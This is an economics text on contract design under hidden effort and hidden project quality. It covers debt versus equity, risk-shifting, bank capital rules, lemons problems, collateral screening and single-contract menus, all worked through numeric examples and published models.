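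Both remedies fail if the agent can hide the extra 18. Minelli and Modica (2009), in *Credit Market Failures and Policy*, make this point about firms with different projects, where share finance reaches the first best only if the bank can observe returns. In the running example, an agent with a 25 percent share could choose the bad project, report a return of 100 after success, hand over 75 as if it were a fixed debt, and keep 43. That is worth 21.50 on average, more than the 20 from the good project. The bonus for a return of 100 has the same weakness and would have to rise to 30 to deter an agent who can pocket the 18. Before choosing equity, the designer should check whether the agent controls the accounts.

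A stake works as it did before, and a stake of 4 is enough to get the good project funded. If the agent puts in 10 and lenders compete, he prefers the bad project only if R_B exceeds 122.50. Stiglitz and Weiss caution that more collateral makes any one risk-averse borrower choose a safer project, but wealthy people, who can most easily post it, may also be the most willing to take risks. A lender who keeps raising the requirement may therefore end up with riskier loans.

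### When the agent can also shirk

Equity looks like the better contract when the agent's only hidden choice is between projects. But suppose he can also shirk on the good project, for the usual private benefit of 9. Working adds only 0.25 × 30 = 7.50 to the value of a 25 percent share, so he shirks. In *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, Krähmer (2025) summarizes the usual view that equity leads to lax effort and debt leads to excessive risk.

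The earlier example with returns of 0, 80 or 120 shows the conflict. Shirking lowers the chance of 120 from 0.4 to 0.1 and leaves the chance of 80 at 0.4. With a debt of 90, the agent is paid only after a return of 120, and he works for an average pay of 12. With equity, he needs a 25 percent share to work, and his average pay rises to 20 because he is also paid after a return of 80.

Now add a gamble that returns 120 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. It returns 54 on average, so it isn't worth its cost.

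| Contract | Agent's average if he works | If he shirks | If he gambles | Investors' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 90 | 12 | 12 | 13.5 | −19.5, because he gambles |
| 25 percent share for the agent | 20 | 20 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Debt of 74.3, agent keeps 66 percent of the rest | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 6.5 |

The contract in the last row is the cheapest one that deters both shirking and gambling. It pays the agent 30 after a return of 120, to make him work, and 3.75 after a return of 80, so that he has something to lose by gambling. Investors can provide these payments by holding debt of about 74.3 and roughly a third of the shares. If the gamble succeeded half the time, the agent would need 7.50 after a return of 80, and the debt would fall to 66.7.

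Biais and Casamatta (1999), in *Optimal Leverage and Aggregate Investment*, study managers who are tempted both to shirk, because their effort is hidden, and to switch to riskier, less profitable ventures (risk-shifting). When risk-shifting is the more severe problem, a combination of debt and equity gives managers the right incentives. When effort is the more severe problem, the contract also needs stock options, which are worth most when results are very good. Across the economy, investment and output fall as either problem gets worse. Firms use less debt when risk-shifting worsens and more when the effort problem worsens.

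In other models, one of the two pure contracts is best. In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020), the agent works, sees how the project is going, and can then add any amount of risk that leaves the average return unchanged. Suppose the project is heading for a return of 70 and the agent owes 70. He would get nothing, so he gains by taking an even chance of 40 or 100, which is worth 15 to him and costs the lender 15. Any contract whose rewards get steeper as output rises gives the agent a reason to make this kind of bet. A contract whose rewards flatten out prevents it but gives weaker incentives to work. For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, the best contract is therefore a straight line, such as a fixed share of output.

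Hebert (2018), in *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his benchmark model, debt minimizes the combined loss from lax effort and excessive risk. He shows that this loss depends on how much investors' receipts vary, and that debt makes those receipts vary least among limited-liability contracts with the same average value.

The disagreement seems to depend on how easily the agent can add risk. Adding risk costs him nothing in Barron and colleagues' main model, whereas Hebert's agent bears a cost for changing the odds. When Barron and colleagues make added risk costly to the agent, their best contract also becomes steeper at high outcomes, though not steep enough to make him gamble. A lender should therefore worry more about using debt to finance a hedge fund, which can change its risk in an afternoon, than a company that runs a toll bridge.

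The choice between debt and equity matters less when only two returns can occur. Krähmer lets the entrepreneur choose any probability distribution over returns, at a cost, and considers young firms that find a breakthrough easier to achieve than reliable returns. The best plan for such a firm produces only the lowest or the highest possible return, and both debt and equity can support it.

### Banks that gamble with deposits

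A bank is an agent that borrows from its depositors. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) model a bank that can buy either a prudent asset, which returns α for certain, or a gambling asset, which returns a larger γ with probability θ and otherwise too little to repay depositors. The prudent asset has the higher average return. The government closes any bank that can't repay. It also insures deposits, so depositors don't care which asset the bank buys.

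A bank that fails also loses its future profits, which the authors call its franchise value. The bank stays prudent if it owes depositors no more than

(1 − δ)·(1 + k)·(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δ·(α(1 + k) − ρk)

per unit of deposits. Here δ is the weight it puts on next year's profit compared with this year's, k is its own capital per unit of deposits, and ρ is what that capital costs. If the bank has no capital and doesn't care about the future, both k and δ are zero, and the formula is the debt limit from above with a good project that always succeeds.

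Suppose each 100 of deposits can earn 110 for certain, or 130 with probability 0.7 and 50 otherwise, and that δ is 0.9. A bank without capital stays prudent as long as it pays depositors no more than 105.3. At that payment, gambling would add 12.6 to this year's expected profit, which equals the expected loss from a 30 percent chance of losing future profits worth 42. Competition for deposits pushes the payment up towards 110, which shrinks future profits towards zero and leads the bank to gamble.

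Regulators usually respond by requiring banks to hold capital, which works like the agent's stake. Hellmann and colleagues point out that capital is also expensive, so the requirement lowers future profits and gives the bank less to lose. Suppose the bank in the example must hold 10 of capital for every 100 of deposits. If each 100 of capital costs the bank 115 a year, it can pay depositors up to 105.5 and stay prudent. If the capital costs 120, the limit falls to 105.1, and the requirement has made gambling more tempting.

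They show that a capital requirement combined with a ceiling on deposit rates can always do better than a capital requirement alone. Without a ceiling, a bank can draw deposits away from its rivals by paying slightly more, and then gamble with the money. They admit that ceilings have drawbacks in rich countries. American banks in the 1960s and 1970s competed with gifts and new branches instead, and savers can now move their money into products such as money-market funds.

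They also cite Michael Keeley's 1990 finding that reforms which increased competition among American banks were associated with lower franchise values and more failures in the 1980s. This fits the model, but the reforms also gave banks new ways to take risks, so lower franchise values may not explain all of the failures.

### When the agent must investigate first

The agents in these models know the odds before they choose. A manager often has to investigate to learn the odds, and the contract must then reward the investigation as well as the choice. James Malcomson (2011), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, found that limited liability need not lead to riskier decisions in this case.

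In one example, a manager can choose a safe project that returns 70 or a risky one that is equally likely to return 120 or nothing. He can find out beforehand whether the risky project will succeed, at an effort cost of 3. Investigating is efficient because it raises the average return from 70 to 95.

The manager won't investigate if the principal pays only for a return of 120, in which case he takes the risky project, or pays the same for 70 as for 120, in which case he takes the safe one. The cheapest contract that makes him investigate pays 6 after a return of 70 and 12 after a return of 120. He then takes the risky project only when he knows it will succeed. He earns 9 on average, or 6 after the cost of the investigation, which is what he would earn under this contract by choosing either project without investigating.

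The manager still can't lose money and still earns a rent of 6, but he takes no more risk than the first best requires. The payment for the safe result keeps him from gambling. Under a debt of 65, he would keep 5 after the safe result and 55 after the risky success. He would earn 27 on average if he investigated, after the cost of investigating, and 27.50 if he gambled without investigating, so he would gamble.

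## When the agent knows the project's quality before signing

An entrepreneur who has spent two years developing a product usually knows better than any bank whether it will sell. This problem, called adverse selection, can block good investments even when the agent has no chance to shirk.

This section removes the hidden action to isolate the problem of hidden quality. The project still costs 60 and returns 100 if it succeeds, and there is no private benefit. The chance of success is fixed before the parties meet, at 0.8 for a good project and 0.5 for a bad one. A good project has an expected net value of 20 and a bad one −10, so the first best is to fund only the good ones. Each agent knows the quality of his own project, but lenders know only λ, the share of projects that are good. For now, agents have no money, and competition makes lenders break even.

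If lenders could tell the types apart, a good type would promise to repay 75 and would keep 20 on average. A bad type would get no loan, because even if it promised the full 100, it would repay only 50 on average.

### One contract for everyone

Lenders who can't tell the types apart have to offer everyone the same terms. A penniless bad type has nothing to lose, so he applies whenever a good type does. A lender who asks for a repayment of D collects (0.5 + 0.3λ)·D on average, and D can't exceed 100. It can therefore break even only if

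(0.5 + 0.3λ)·100 ≥ 60, or λ ≥ 1/3.

| Share of good projects | Repayment | Good type's gain | Bad type's gain | Joint gain per applicant | First-best gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no loans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 92.3 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 81.1 | 15.1 | 9.5 | 14 | 16 |

Good projects go unfunded below the one-third threshold, while above it lenders fund bad projects along with the good. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car that George Akerlof used in his 1970 analysis of markets where sellers know more than buyers.

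When half the projects are good, a lender gains 13.8 on each loan to a good type and loses the same amount on each loan to a bad one. Of the 13.8 that a good type gives up in this cross-subsidy, only 3.8 reaches a bad type. The other 10 is wasted covering the loss on the bad project.

The threshold is sensitive to how likely good projects are to succeed. *Adverse Selection in the Credit Market*, a textbook chapter, uses the same cost and return but gives good projects a 75 percent chance of success instead of 80, which raises the threshold to 40 percent. In general, the threshold is (I − p_L·R)/(Δp·R). This is also the share of good projects at which funding everyone becomes better than funding no one, so lenders don't turn away a pool worth funding as a whole. The loss arises because they must fund either every project in the pool or none.

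### Too much investment or too little

The example so far follows de Meza and Webb's *Too much investment* (1987), where hidden quality causes overinvestment. Their remedy is to raise the interest rate above its market level. Suppose half the projects are good and every agent could earn 3 in another job. At a repayment of 92.3, both types prefer to borrow. At 95, a bad type expects only 2.5 from borrowing and takes the job, while a good type expects 4 and still borrows. Lenders would then make 16 on each loan, and competition would push the rate back down. A government tax of 16 per loan would keep the repayment at 95, so only good projects would go ahead.

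Stiglitz and Weiss reach the opposite result about who applies. In their model, the types have the same average return but different risk. The example here keeps the type that succeeds with probability 0.8 and returns 100, now called safe, and replaces the bad type with a risky one that succeeds with probability 0.5 and returns 160. Both types return 80 on average and have a net value of 20, so the first best is to fund everyone.

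A safe type gains nothing from a loan if he owes more than 100, whereas a risky type will promise up to 160. The chances of repayment are the same as before, so lenders can again serve everyone at 100 or less only if λ, now the share of safe projects, is at least one-third. Below that, lenders ask for 120, the safe types leave, and only risky projects get funded.

| | Same return, different chance of success | Same average return, different risk |
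|---|---|---|
| λ below 1/3 | No loans, good projects lost | Risky projects funded, safe ones lost |
| λ above 1/3 | Everyone funded, bad projects included | Everyone funded, as in the first best |
| Who leaves first as the rate rises | Bad types, if they have another job | Safe types |

The two cases call for opposite policies. If one project in five is good (or safe), a lender who asks everyone for 100 collects 56 on average and is 4 short. A subsidy of 4 per loan would get everyone funded in both cases, but it would raise the joint gain by 4 per applicant with safe and risky types and lower it by 4 with good and bad types. Governments often intervene on a large scale without knowing which case they face. Gale (1990), in *Collateral, Rationing, and Government Intervention in Credit Markets*, put the US government's direct loans at over $222 billion at the end of 1988, and its guarantees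 at about $550 billion more.

Minelli and Modica had poorer regions such as Southern Italy in mind. They think excluding safe firms matters more there because banks have plenty of deposits to lend. Banks there also face little competition, which makes exclusion more likely. A single lender facing safe and risky types can ask for 100 and serve everyone, or ask for 160 and take the whole return from the risky types. By Minelli and Modica's formula, the lender serves everyone only if at least 60 percent of projects are safe.

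Real borrowers differ in both their returns and their chances of success. Boadway and Keen (2004), in *Financing New Investments under Asymmetric Information*, allow any combination of the two and find that the same market can leave good projects unfunded and fund bad ones. Suppose lenders ask for 92.3, which breaks even when the average chance of success is 0.65. An agent with a 90 percent chance of returning 80 has a project worth 12, but he doesn't apply because he would owe more than the project can return. An agent with a 40 percent chance of returning 130 has a project worth −8, but he applies because he expects to keep 15. The good projects that go unfunded are always safer than the average funded project, and the bad projects that get funded are always riskier.

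Boadway and Keen also show that underinvestment isn't the only problem in the case with equal average returns if lenders have to pay to verify each failure. Suppose each verification costs 25. A project with a one-in-ten chance of returning 800 is then worth 80 − 60 − 22.5 = −2.5, yet its owner is the most eager to borrow.

As with risk-shifting, equity solves the problem when average returns are equal and investors can see what each project earns. Both types can then sell a 75 percent share and keep the 20 their projects are worth. Equity doesn't help with good and bad types, because when every success returns 100, a 92.3 percent share pays the same as a debt of 92.3. De Meza and Webb accordingly find that firms would use equity under the Stiglitz-Weiss assumptions and debt under their own. When Boadway and Keen let firms choose between the two, too many projects go ahead under both, as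 long as checking returns is cheap.

### Does the selection effect lead to rationing?

With equal numbers of safe and risky types, a lender's average receipts rise to 65 as the repayment rises to 100. When the repayment goes just above 100, the safe types leave and average receipts drop to 50. Stiglitz and Weiss argued that this selection effect of interest rates can cause credit rationing, as the incentive effect can.

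Arnold (2005), in *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model*, found a flaw in the usual version of this argument, which assumes that the lender's receipts peak at an intermediate rate. In this model, receipts are always highest at the highest rate anyone will pay. Only the riskiest borrowers remain at that rate, and they keep nothing, so the lender gets the whole average return. In the example, receipts return to 65 when the repayment reaches 130 and rise to 80 when it reaches 160.

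Suppose there are 50 safe and 50 risky loan applicants, and savers who want a return of 65 will fund only 60 loans. Lenders make 20 loans at a repayment of 100, 10 to each type. The 40 rejected risky applicants then borrow at 130. The 40 rejected safe applicants get no loan, but they wouldn't want one at 130. Arnold calls it a semantic question whether this is still rationing.

Arnold and Riley (2009) later published, under the same title, the result that rationing requires at least two interest rates and that everyone willing to pay the higher one gets a loan. Lu and Rong (2018) reply in *Unbounded returns and the possibility of credit rationing* that this depends on project returns having an upper limit. The dispute doesn't affect the underinvestment result, since safe projects worth 20 can go unfunded whether or not this is called rationing.

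### A stake that only good types will risk

Now go back to good and bad types, and suppose that agents have money. An agent puts in A and borrows 60 − A. If only good types apply, lenders break even with a repayment of (60 − A)/0.8. A bad type who applied on those terms would expect

0.5 × (100 − (60 − A)/0.8) − A = 12.5 − 0.375·A,

which falls to zero at A = 33.3. At that stake, the agent borrows 26.7 and owes 33.3. He ends up 33.3 ahead after success and 33.3 behind after failure. A good type wins this bet four times in five and gains 20 on average. A bad type wins it half the time and gains nothing, so he stays away. This restores the first best for any share of good projects, and good types keep the full value of their projects.

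Hidden effort alone required a stake of only 4. There the stake covered the gap between the cost and the pledgeable income, so a more valuable project needed a smaller one. Here the smallest stake is

A = p_L·(p_H·R − I)/Δp,

which rises with the value of the good project, because a bad type has more to gain from posing as a good one. If a success returned 105 instead of 100, it would rise from 33.3 to 40.

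The stake has to be this large only because competing lenders give good types such favourable terms. A single principal could ask for a stake of 1 and a repayment of 98. A bad type would then expect to gain 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, a good type would expect to gain 0.6, and the principal would expect to keep 19.4. So with hidden quality, unlike with hidden effort, a principal who sets the terms can fund the right projects and keep nearly all the surplus, even if the agent has very little money.

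Competing lenders could try something similar with agents who have 10, by lending 50 and asking for 80 in return. Bad types would gain nothing, good types would gain 6, and lenders would make 14 on each loan. A rival who undercut them would attract the bad types too and lose money unless at least about 42 percent of projects were good. An agent with a little wealth can therefore get a good project funded even when good projects are scarce.

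A principal could do without a stake by paying 1 after success and 0.65 to any agent who admits that his project is bad. A firm might do this with its own managers, but a bank that tried it would attract people who had no project.

### Collateral and other ways to separate the types

Collateral can separate the types too. If the lender values the property as highly as the agent does, a pledge of 33.3 with a repayment of 66.7 gives the same payoffs as the cash stake.

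Bester (1985), in *Screening vs. Rationing in Credit Markets with Imperfect Information*, applied this idea to the debate over credit rationing. Banks offer a low interest rate to borrowers who pledge collateral and a higher one to those who don't, and borrowers reveal their risk by which they choose. Clemenz (1986), in *Screening vs. Rationing*, quotes an earlier version of the paper in which Bester concludes that banks reject no borrower in equilibrium.

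For example, suppose the weaker type succeeds with probability 0.7, so that his project is worth 10 and both types deserve funding. Lenders value the pledged property at half what it is worth to the owner. They can offer this menu:

| Contract | Pledge | Repayment | Strong type's gain | Weak type's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With collateral | 35.3 | 70.6 | 16.5 | 10 |
| Without collateral | none | 85.7 | 11.4 | 10 |

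Strong types choose the first contract. Weak types are indifferent between the two and, by convention, take the second. Lenders break even on both contracts and fund every project. But the property loses half its value whenever lenders seize it, and this loss costs a strong type 3.5 on average.

This menu fails once strong types make up more than about 56 percent of borrowers, because they would then rather take the same loan without collateral as the weak types than pay the 3.5. Boadway and Keen likewise note that separation can survive only if there are enough high-risk borrowers.

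They also conclude that lenders can separate types who would both get loans by requiring collateral, but not by requiring the agent to invest his own money. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because if the lender values the property fully, the pledge and the cash stake would each have to cover the entire 60 in the example. A borrower with that much cash wouldn't need a loan, but a borrower without it might well own a house he could pledge.

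Theoretical results differ on whether a lender without competitors would use collateral. Besanko and Thakor (1987), in *Collateral and Rationing*, find that competing banks use it to sort borrowers but that a monopolist never does, and lends less as a result. In Minelli and Modica's model, the monopolist does use it. With the safe and risky types from before, it would ask safe borrowers to pledge 80, more than the loan, and would take the whole gain from both types. Capra (2009), in *Moral hazard and credit screening*, tested menus like Bester's in an experiment and found that the right combinations of collateral and interest rate separated borrowers by risk.

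Good types may also pay to prove their quality. Suppose half the projects are good and the bad ones again succeed half the time. An audit that reveals an agent's type costs 12, which he can pay out of later earnings. A good type gains 20 − 12 = 8 with the audit and 6.2 from the common loan, so he buys the audit. Bad types then lose their funding. For each pair of one good and one bad agent, the joint gain falls from 10 to 8, because the audit costs 12 and saves only 10 by stopping the bad project. Boadway and Keen find that, in general, such signals may raise or lower total welfare.

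### Signing before the agent knows

Lenders face these difficulties because the agent already knows his type when he signs. Suppose instead that the principal owns the project, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the agent learns its quality only after signing. The principal can sell him the project outright for 10. The agent then invests 60 if the project is good, expecting to get back 80, and drops it if it is bad. He breaks even on average, and the principal keeps the entire first-best gain of 10. If only one project in five were good, the price would be 4, and the sale would still lead to first-best investment, even though lenders facing an agent who already knew his type would fund nothing at those odds.

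In this example the principal could also wait until the agent knew his type and charge 20, since only a good type would buy. The timing matters more when both projects are worth doing. If the weaker project succeeds with probability 0.7, the principal can charge 15 before the agent learns his type, and the agent goes ahead with either project. A principal who sells afterward can charge 20 and forgo the weaker projects, or charge 10 and leave good types with a gain of 10. Either price brings in only 10 on average.

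Laffont and Martimort prove the general result for a risk-neutral agent who will learn his production costs after signing. Charging him a fixed fee equal to the expected gain leads him to produce the efficient amount at either cost. As with hidden effort, the fixed fee suits a principal who dislikes risk. They credit Loeb and Magat with applying the idea to regulation in 1979. A regulator can get efficient prices from a firm that will know its costs better than the regulator does, provided the firm accepts the terms before learning them.

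The agent must be able to bear the loss. An agent who pays 15 and then learns that the project is weak loses 5 on average, and he loses 75 if he invests and the project fails. If he is due to pay the 15 later, a court must enforce the payment, because he would rather abandon the contract.

In Laffont and Martimort's model, when the agent can bear only part of the loss, the principal asks for less output when costs are high, which narrows the gap between the agent's earnings at low and high costs. When the agent can bear hardly any of the loss, output is no more efficient than if the parties had signed after he knew his costs. A risk-averse agent also produces too little when costs are high, because he wants extra pay for bearing the risk.

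The principal also has to be sure that the agent doesn't yet know the project's quality. If the agent has secretly tested the product, he will pay 15 for a strong project and refuse a weak one. The principal then collects 7.5 on average instead of 15, and the weak project, which was worth 10, never starts.

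## Hidden quality and hidden effort together

An agent who privately knows his project's quality can usually also neglect the project once he has the money. A contract that would solve either problem alone may fail when both are present.

Suppose the principal has already spent the 60 and must only decide how to pay the agent, who has no money. A success still returns 100, the private benefit B is 4.5, and every project succeeds 80 percent of the time if the agent works. If the agent shirks, a fragile project succeeds 50 percent of the time and a sturdy one 60 percent. Only the agent knows which kind he has.

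A principal who also knew the project's type would pay a bonus of 4.5/0.3 = 15 for a fragile project and 4.5/0.2 = 22.5 for a sturdy one. If the principal has to ask, every agent will call his project sturdy.

### Lying and shirking at once

The principal might try to get honest answers by adding a fixed payment of 6 to the smaller bonus. Both contracts then pay an agent who works 18 on average, so nobody seems to have a reason to lie. An agent with a sturdy project has these options:

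| | He works | He shirks |
|---|---|---|
| He says the project is sturdy | 18 | 18 |
| He says the project is fragile | 18 | 19.5 |

The agent gains nothing by only lying or only shirking, but he gains 1.5 by doing both, because the bonus of 15 is too small to make him work and he receives the fixed payment whatever the outcome. The principal then keeps 45 from him instead of the expected 62.

Economists call it a double deviation when an agent both lies to the principal and disobeys. *Who and How?* (Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2025) stresses that a menu can fail because agents gain from a double deviation, even if they would gain nothing by lying and then acting as the principal asks, or by telling the truth and then disobeying.

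Changing the fixed payments doesn't help. Both kinds of agent succeed 80 percent of the time when they work, so the two contracts must pay workers the same on average, or they will all take the one that pays more. But the contract with the bonus of 15 is always worth 1.5 more to a sturdy agent who shirks than to anyone who works. To get everyone to work, the principal has to offer everyone a bonus of at least 22.5.

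Finding a good menu looks difficult because an agent with ten possible types and ten possible actions has 99 ways to deviate. The extended revelation principle, which Laffont and Martimort credit to Roger Myerson's work in 1982, narrows the search. The principal loses nothing by considering only menus in which each agent reports his type honestly and then takes the action the principal recommends.

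Laffont and Martimort prove this by starting from any contract. The principal works out what each type would say and do under it, then writes a new menu that gives each type the same terms directly and recommends the same action. Every option in the new menu was already available under the original contract, so nobody can gain by lying or disobeying. The principal must still deter all 99 deviations. Castro-Pires and his co-authors keep track of them by also specifying what each type would do after each possible lie.

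### When agents can bear losses

If these agents each had 18 to lose, the principal could charge 18 at the start and offer everyone a bonus of 22.5. Both kinds of agent would work and earn zero on average, and the principal would keep the full 80 without learning which project was which.

Hidden quality can still cost the principal something when agents are rich, but hidden effort need not add to that cost. Suppose that, in the cost-of-effort form of the running example, effort costs some agents 9 and others 6. If the principal could see effort and wanted everyone to work, it would have to pay everyone 9, so the agents with the lower cost would gain 3. If it can't see effort, it can pay 15 after success and collect 15 after failure. Everyone still works, agents who work still receive 9 on average, and those with the lower cost still gain 3.

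*Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) attributes results of this kind to Picard (1987), Melumad and Reichelstein (1989), and Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992). In those papers, the agent has private information only about the cost of effort, and output depends on both effort and chance. Under certain conditions, the principal does as well as if chance played no part.

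The result no longer holds when the agent also has private information about the probability of success. In this example, the private benefit is again 9 and the project still costs 60. Strong projects succeed with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.5 if the agent shirks, while weak projects succeed with probability 0.7 and 0.4. Both types are worth funding, with net values of 20 and 10. A principal who could enforce work would pay the agent nothing in either outcome and keep the full net value, without needing to know the type. A principal who knew the type but couldn't see the action would also keep the full net value, by using the penalty contract.

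When effort and quality are both hidden, the agent needs a bonus of 30, and a weak agent will sign only if he gets at least 9 after success and loses no more than 21 after failure. A strong agent who takes that contract earns 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 21 = 3. The principal can't avoid paying this 3 by offering strong agents a separate contract, because a strong agent can always claim to be weak. If more than about 77 percent of projects are strong, the principal prefers to save the 3 by turning weak projects away, and investments worth 10 each are lost even though nobody is poor.

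The size of the bonus now matters too. When only effort was hidden, selling the project worked as well as the smallest penalty. With quality hidden as well, a sale at 70, the most a weak agent would pay, leaves a strong agent with 10 instead of 3.

Hidden effort can do harm even when agents' only other private information is how hard they find it to make that effort. In one of Castro-Pires and colleagues' examples, risk-neutral agents can bear any loss and differ only in how hard they find it to raise the chance of a high output. A principal who could see effort would ask abler agents for more, but only slightly more among the less able. Since abler agents also need less encouragement, a principal who had to use bonuses would want to give the abler agents in this group smaller ones. Those agents would then claim to be less able, take a bigger bonus and work harder than intended. The best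 the principal can do is offer everyone the same contract, under which the least able agents work less than they would if effort were visible and abler ones work more.

### Two rents that add up

When agents have no money, the principal must pay them a separate rent because their effort is hidden. Laffont and Martimort study a buyer who orders goods from a supplier. Only the supplier knows whether the cost per unit is low or high, and it can make an unseen effort to improve quality. The buyer sees how much arrives and whether it is good. Pay must always cover the cost of production.

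Suppose a buyer wants ten units, which some suppliers can make for 3 each and others for 5 each. The order is worth 110 if the quality is good and 10 if it is poor. Effort costs the supplier 6 and raises the chance of good quality from 0.5 to 0.8, so the buyer needs to offer a bonus of 6/0.3 = 20 to induce effort. To deal with both kinds of supplier, the buyer pays 50 for the order plus 20 if the quality is good, or 66 on average.

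| | Low-cost supplier | High-cost supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from hidden effort | 10 | 10 |
| Rent from hidden cost | 20 | 0 |
| Total rent | 30 | 10 |
| Buyer's gain | 24 | 24 |

The two rents add together, because a low-cost supplier who poses as a high-cost one saves 20 on production and collects the same bonus as any other supplier.

The buyer can also offer only 30 for the order plus the bonus. High-cost suppliers then refuse, and the buyer gains 44 from each low-cost one. This is the better choice if more than 55 percent of suppliers have low costs. If the buyer could see effort, the threshold would be 63 percent. So between 55 and 63 percent, hidden effort shuts out high-cost suppliers who would otherwise have got the order. (The shut-down condition in Laffont and Martimort's 2001 draft also counts the low-cost suppliers' rent from hidden effort. The buyer pays that rent either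 way, so it shouldn't affect the decision.)

In their own model the buyer can vary the size of the order. Low-cost suppliers produce the efficient amount and high-cost ones produce less, the same amounts as if effort were visible. Hidden effort therefore affects only whether the buyer deals with high-cost suppliers.

Insurance is different. When only drivers' risk is hidden, an insurer gives risky drivers full cover and careful ones partial cover, so that risky drivers won't pose as careful. If the insurer also has to encourage safe driving, risky drivers must bear some risk, which makes it more expensive to stop them posing as careful. Laffont and Martimort conclude that careful drivers then get even less cover.

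The results change if the effort comes before the private information. Suppose a supplier doesn't know his costs when he signs, and an effort costing 6 raises his chance of low costs from 0.5 to 0.8. He will make the effort if low costs leave him at least 20 better off than high costs. If the buyer orders ten units from a high-cost supplier, a low-cost supplier could pose as one and save 2 on each unit, so the buyer must leave him a rent of 20. Cutting that order to eight units would reduce the rent to 16, and the supplier would stop making the effort. Because the rent motivates effort, the buyer has a reason to order more than it would if only costs were hidden.

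### Why one contract can be enough

With fragile and sturdy projects, the principal offered everyone the same bonus. Gottlieb and Moreira prove more generally that the best menu contains a single contract if the outcome is either success or failure and the agents are risk-neutral and can't make payments. This holds for any number of types and actions, and for any private information about the odds of success or the cost of effort. The only other condition is that each agent has some action, such as shirking, that costs him nothing or that he enjoys.

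Suppose the principal offers two contracts. The first pays a bonus of 22.5, and the second pays a fixed 8 plus a bonus of 10. Agents with fragile projects take the first contract and work. Agents with sturdy projects take the second and shirk, because it is worth 8 + 6 + 4.5 = 18.5 to them and the first is worth 18. The principal keeps 46 from each sturdy project. Now suppose the principal removes the second contract.

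- Nobody leaves. Pay can't be negative and shirking costs nothing, so any contract is at least as good as none.
- Even if the sturdy agents went on shirking, they would now earn 13.5 in pay instead of 14. They could have chosen the first contract before and didn't, so moving to it can't raise their average pay for the same action. The principal gains the 0.5 that they lose.
- The larger bonus makes them work. The chance of success rises by 0.2, and the principal keeps 77.5 of each extra success, for a further gain of 15.5.

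The principal now keeps 62. The same steps apply to any menu with two outcomes, as long as no bonus exceeds the return from success. A principal who offered a larger bonus would do better to pay nothing.

Limited liability matters in the first step because an agent who could lose money might be only just willing to sign, and removing his contract could then drive him away. Risk neutrality matters in the second step because it means the principal gains whatever the agent loses. A risk-averse agent may value the fixed payment as insurance, and the principal can then save money by offering it.

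The argument shows that some single contract beats any menu, but the highest bonus on the original menu need not be the best one. With fragile and sturdy projects, the principal can pay 22.5, so that everyone works, or 15, so that only agents with fragile projects do:

| Share of fragile projects | Principal's average gain, bonus of 15 | Principal's average gain, bonus of 22.5 | Joint loss under the better bonus |
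|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54.4 | 62 | 0 |
| 50% | 59.5 | 62 | 0 |
| 80% | 64.6 | 62 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 67.2 | 62 | 0.8 |

The larger bonus is better for the principal until fragile projects exceed 11/17 of the total, or about 65 percent. Above that share, the principal does better with the smaller bonus, which saves money on the many fragile projects but leaves the agent unwilling to work on the sturdy ones, even though that work would add 20 to the average return and cost the agent only 4.5. To choose between the bonuses, the principal needs to know the proportions of fragile and sturdy projects, and often doesn't.

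If the investment isn't sunk, hidden quality can also stop good projects from starting. Suppose each project costs 63 instead of 60. A principal who could tell fragile projects from sturdy ones would fund the fragile ones, gaining 5 on each, and reject the sturdy ones, on which it would lose 1 each. A principal who can't tell them apart loses 1 on every project with a bonus of 22.5. With a bonus of 15, it gains 5 on each fragile project and loses 12 on each sturdy one. It therefore invests only if more than 71 percent of projects are fragile. Otherwise it funds nothing, and each forgone project was worth 17.

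Gottlieb and Moreira present their theorem as an answer to the old puzzle of why firms and governments mostly offer one simple contract when theory tends to predict long menus of finely tuned ones. In a version of their model for regulation, the best contract is close to a price cap, under which a company keeps whatever it saves below a set cost. They compare this with Medicare, which pays providers a set amount for a service and lets them keep any savings. The resemblance to real contracts is suggestive, but other researchers attribute their simplicity to the cost of writing complicated ones.

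A menu can be useful again if the principal can see effort. In another of their examples, one type succeeds two-thirds of the time with effort that costs 1, and the other succeeds one-third of the time with effort that costs 2/3. A principal who sees effort offers the first type 3/2 after success and the second a flat 2/3. Each takes the contract meant for him and earns no rent. If effort is hidden, the flat wage gives neither type a reason to work.

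A third outcome can also make a menu worthwhile. Suppose a salesperson sells a car, a van or nothing. One type is good at selling cars and the other at selling vans. Effort costs the salesperson 1/2 and raises the chance of the sale that type is good at from 1/4 to 1/2, by making it less likely that nothing is sold. The chance of the other sale stays at 1/4. The principal can let each type choose a commission of 2 on cars or 2 on vans, which costs 1 on average. A single contract would have to pay 2 on both, at an average cost of 1.5. The menu helps because the types differ in which contract gives them the stronger incentive. With only success and failure, a larger bonus is a stronger incentive for every type. Gottlieb and Moreira's theorem extends to more outcomes only if effort shifts the probabilities in the same proportions, or very nearly so, for every type.

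### Using one rent to pay for the other

Besides success or failure, the buyer in the procurement example sees how much each supplier delivers and the price he agrees to. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, show that this information lets the buyer give efficient suppliers stronger incentives without paying them more.

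Suppose suppliers can make an even greater effort, which costs another 4 and raises the chance of good quality from 0.8 to 0.9. The improvement is efficient because it is worth 10 to the buyer, but suppliers need a bonus of 40 to make the extra effort. If effort alone were hidden, the buyer's average payment for quality would rise from 16 to 36, so it wouldn't ask for the improvement.

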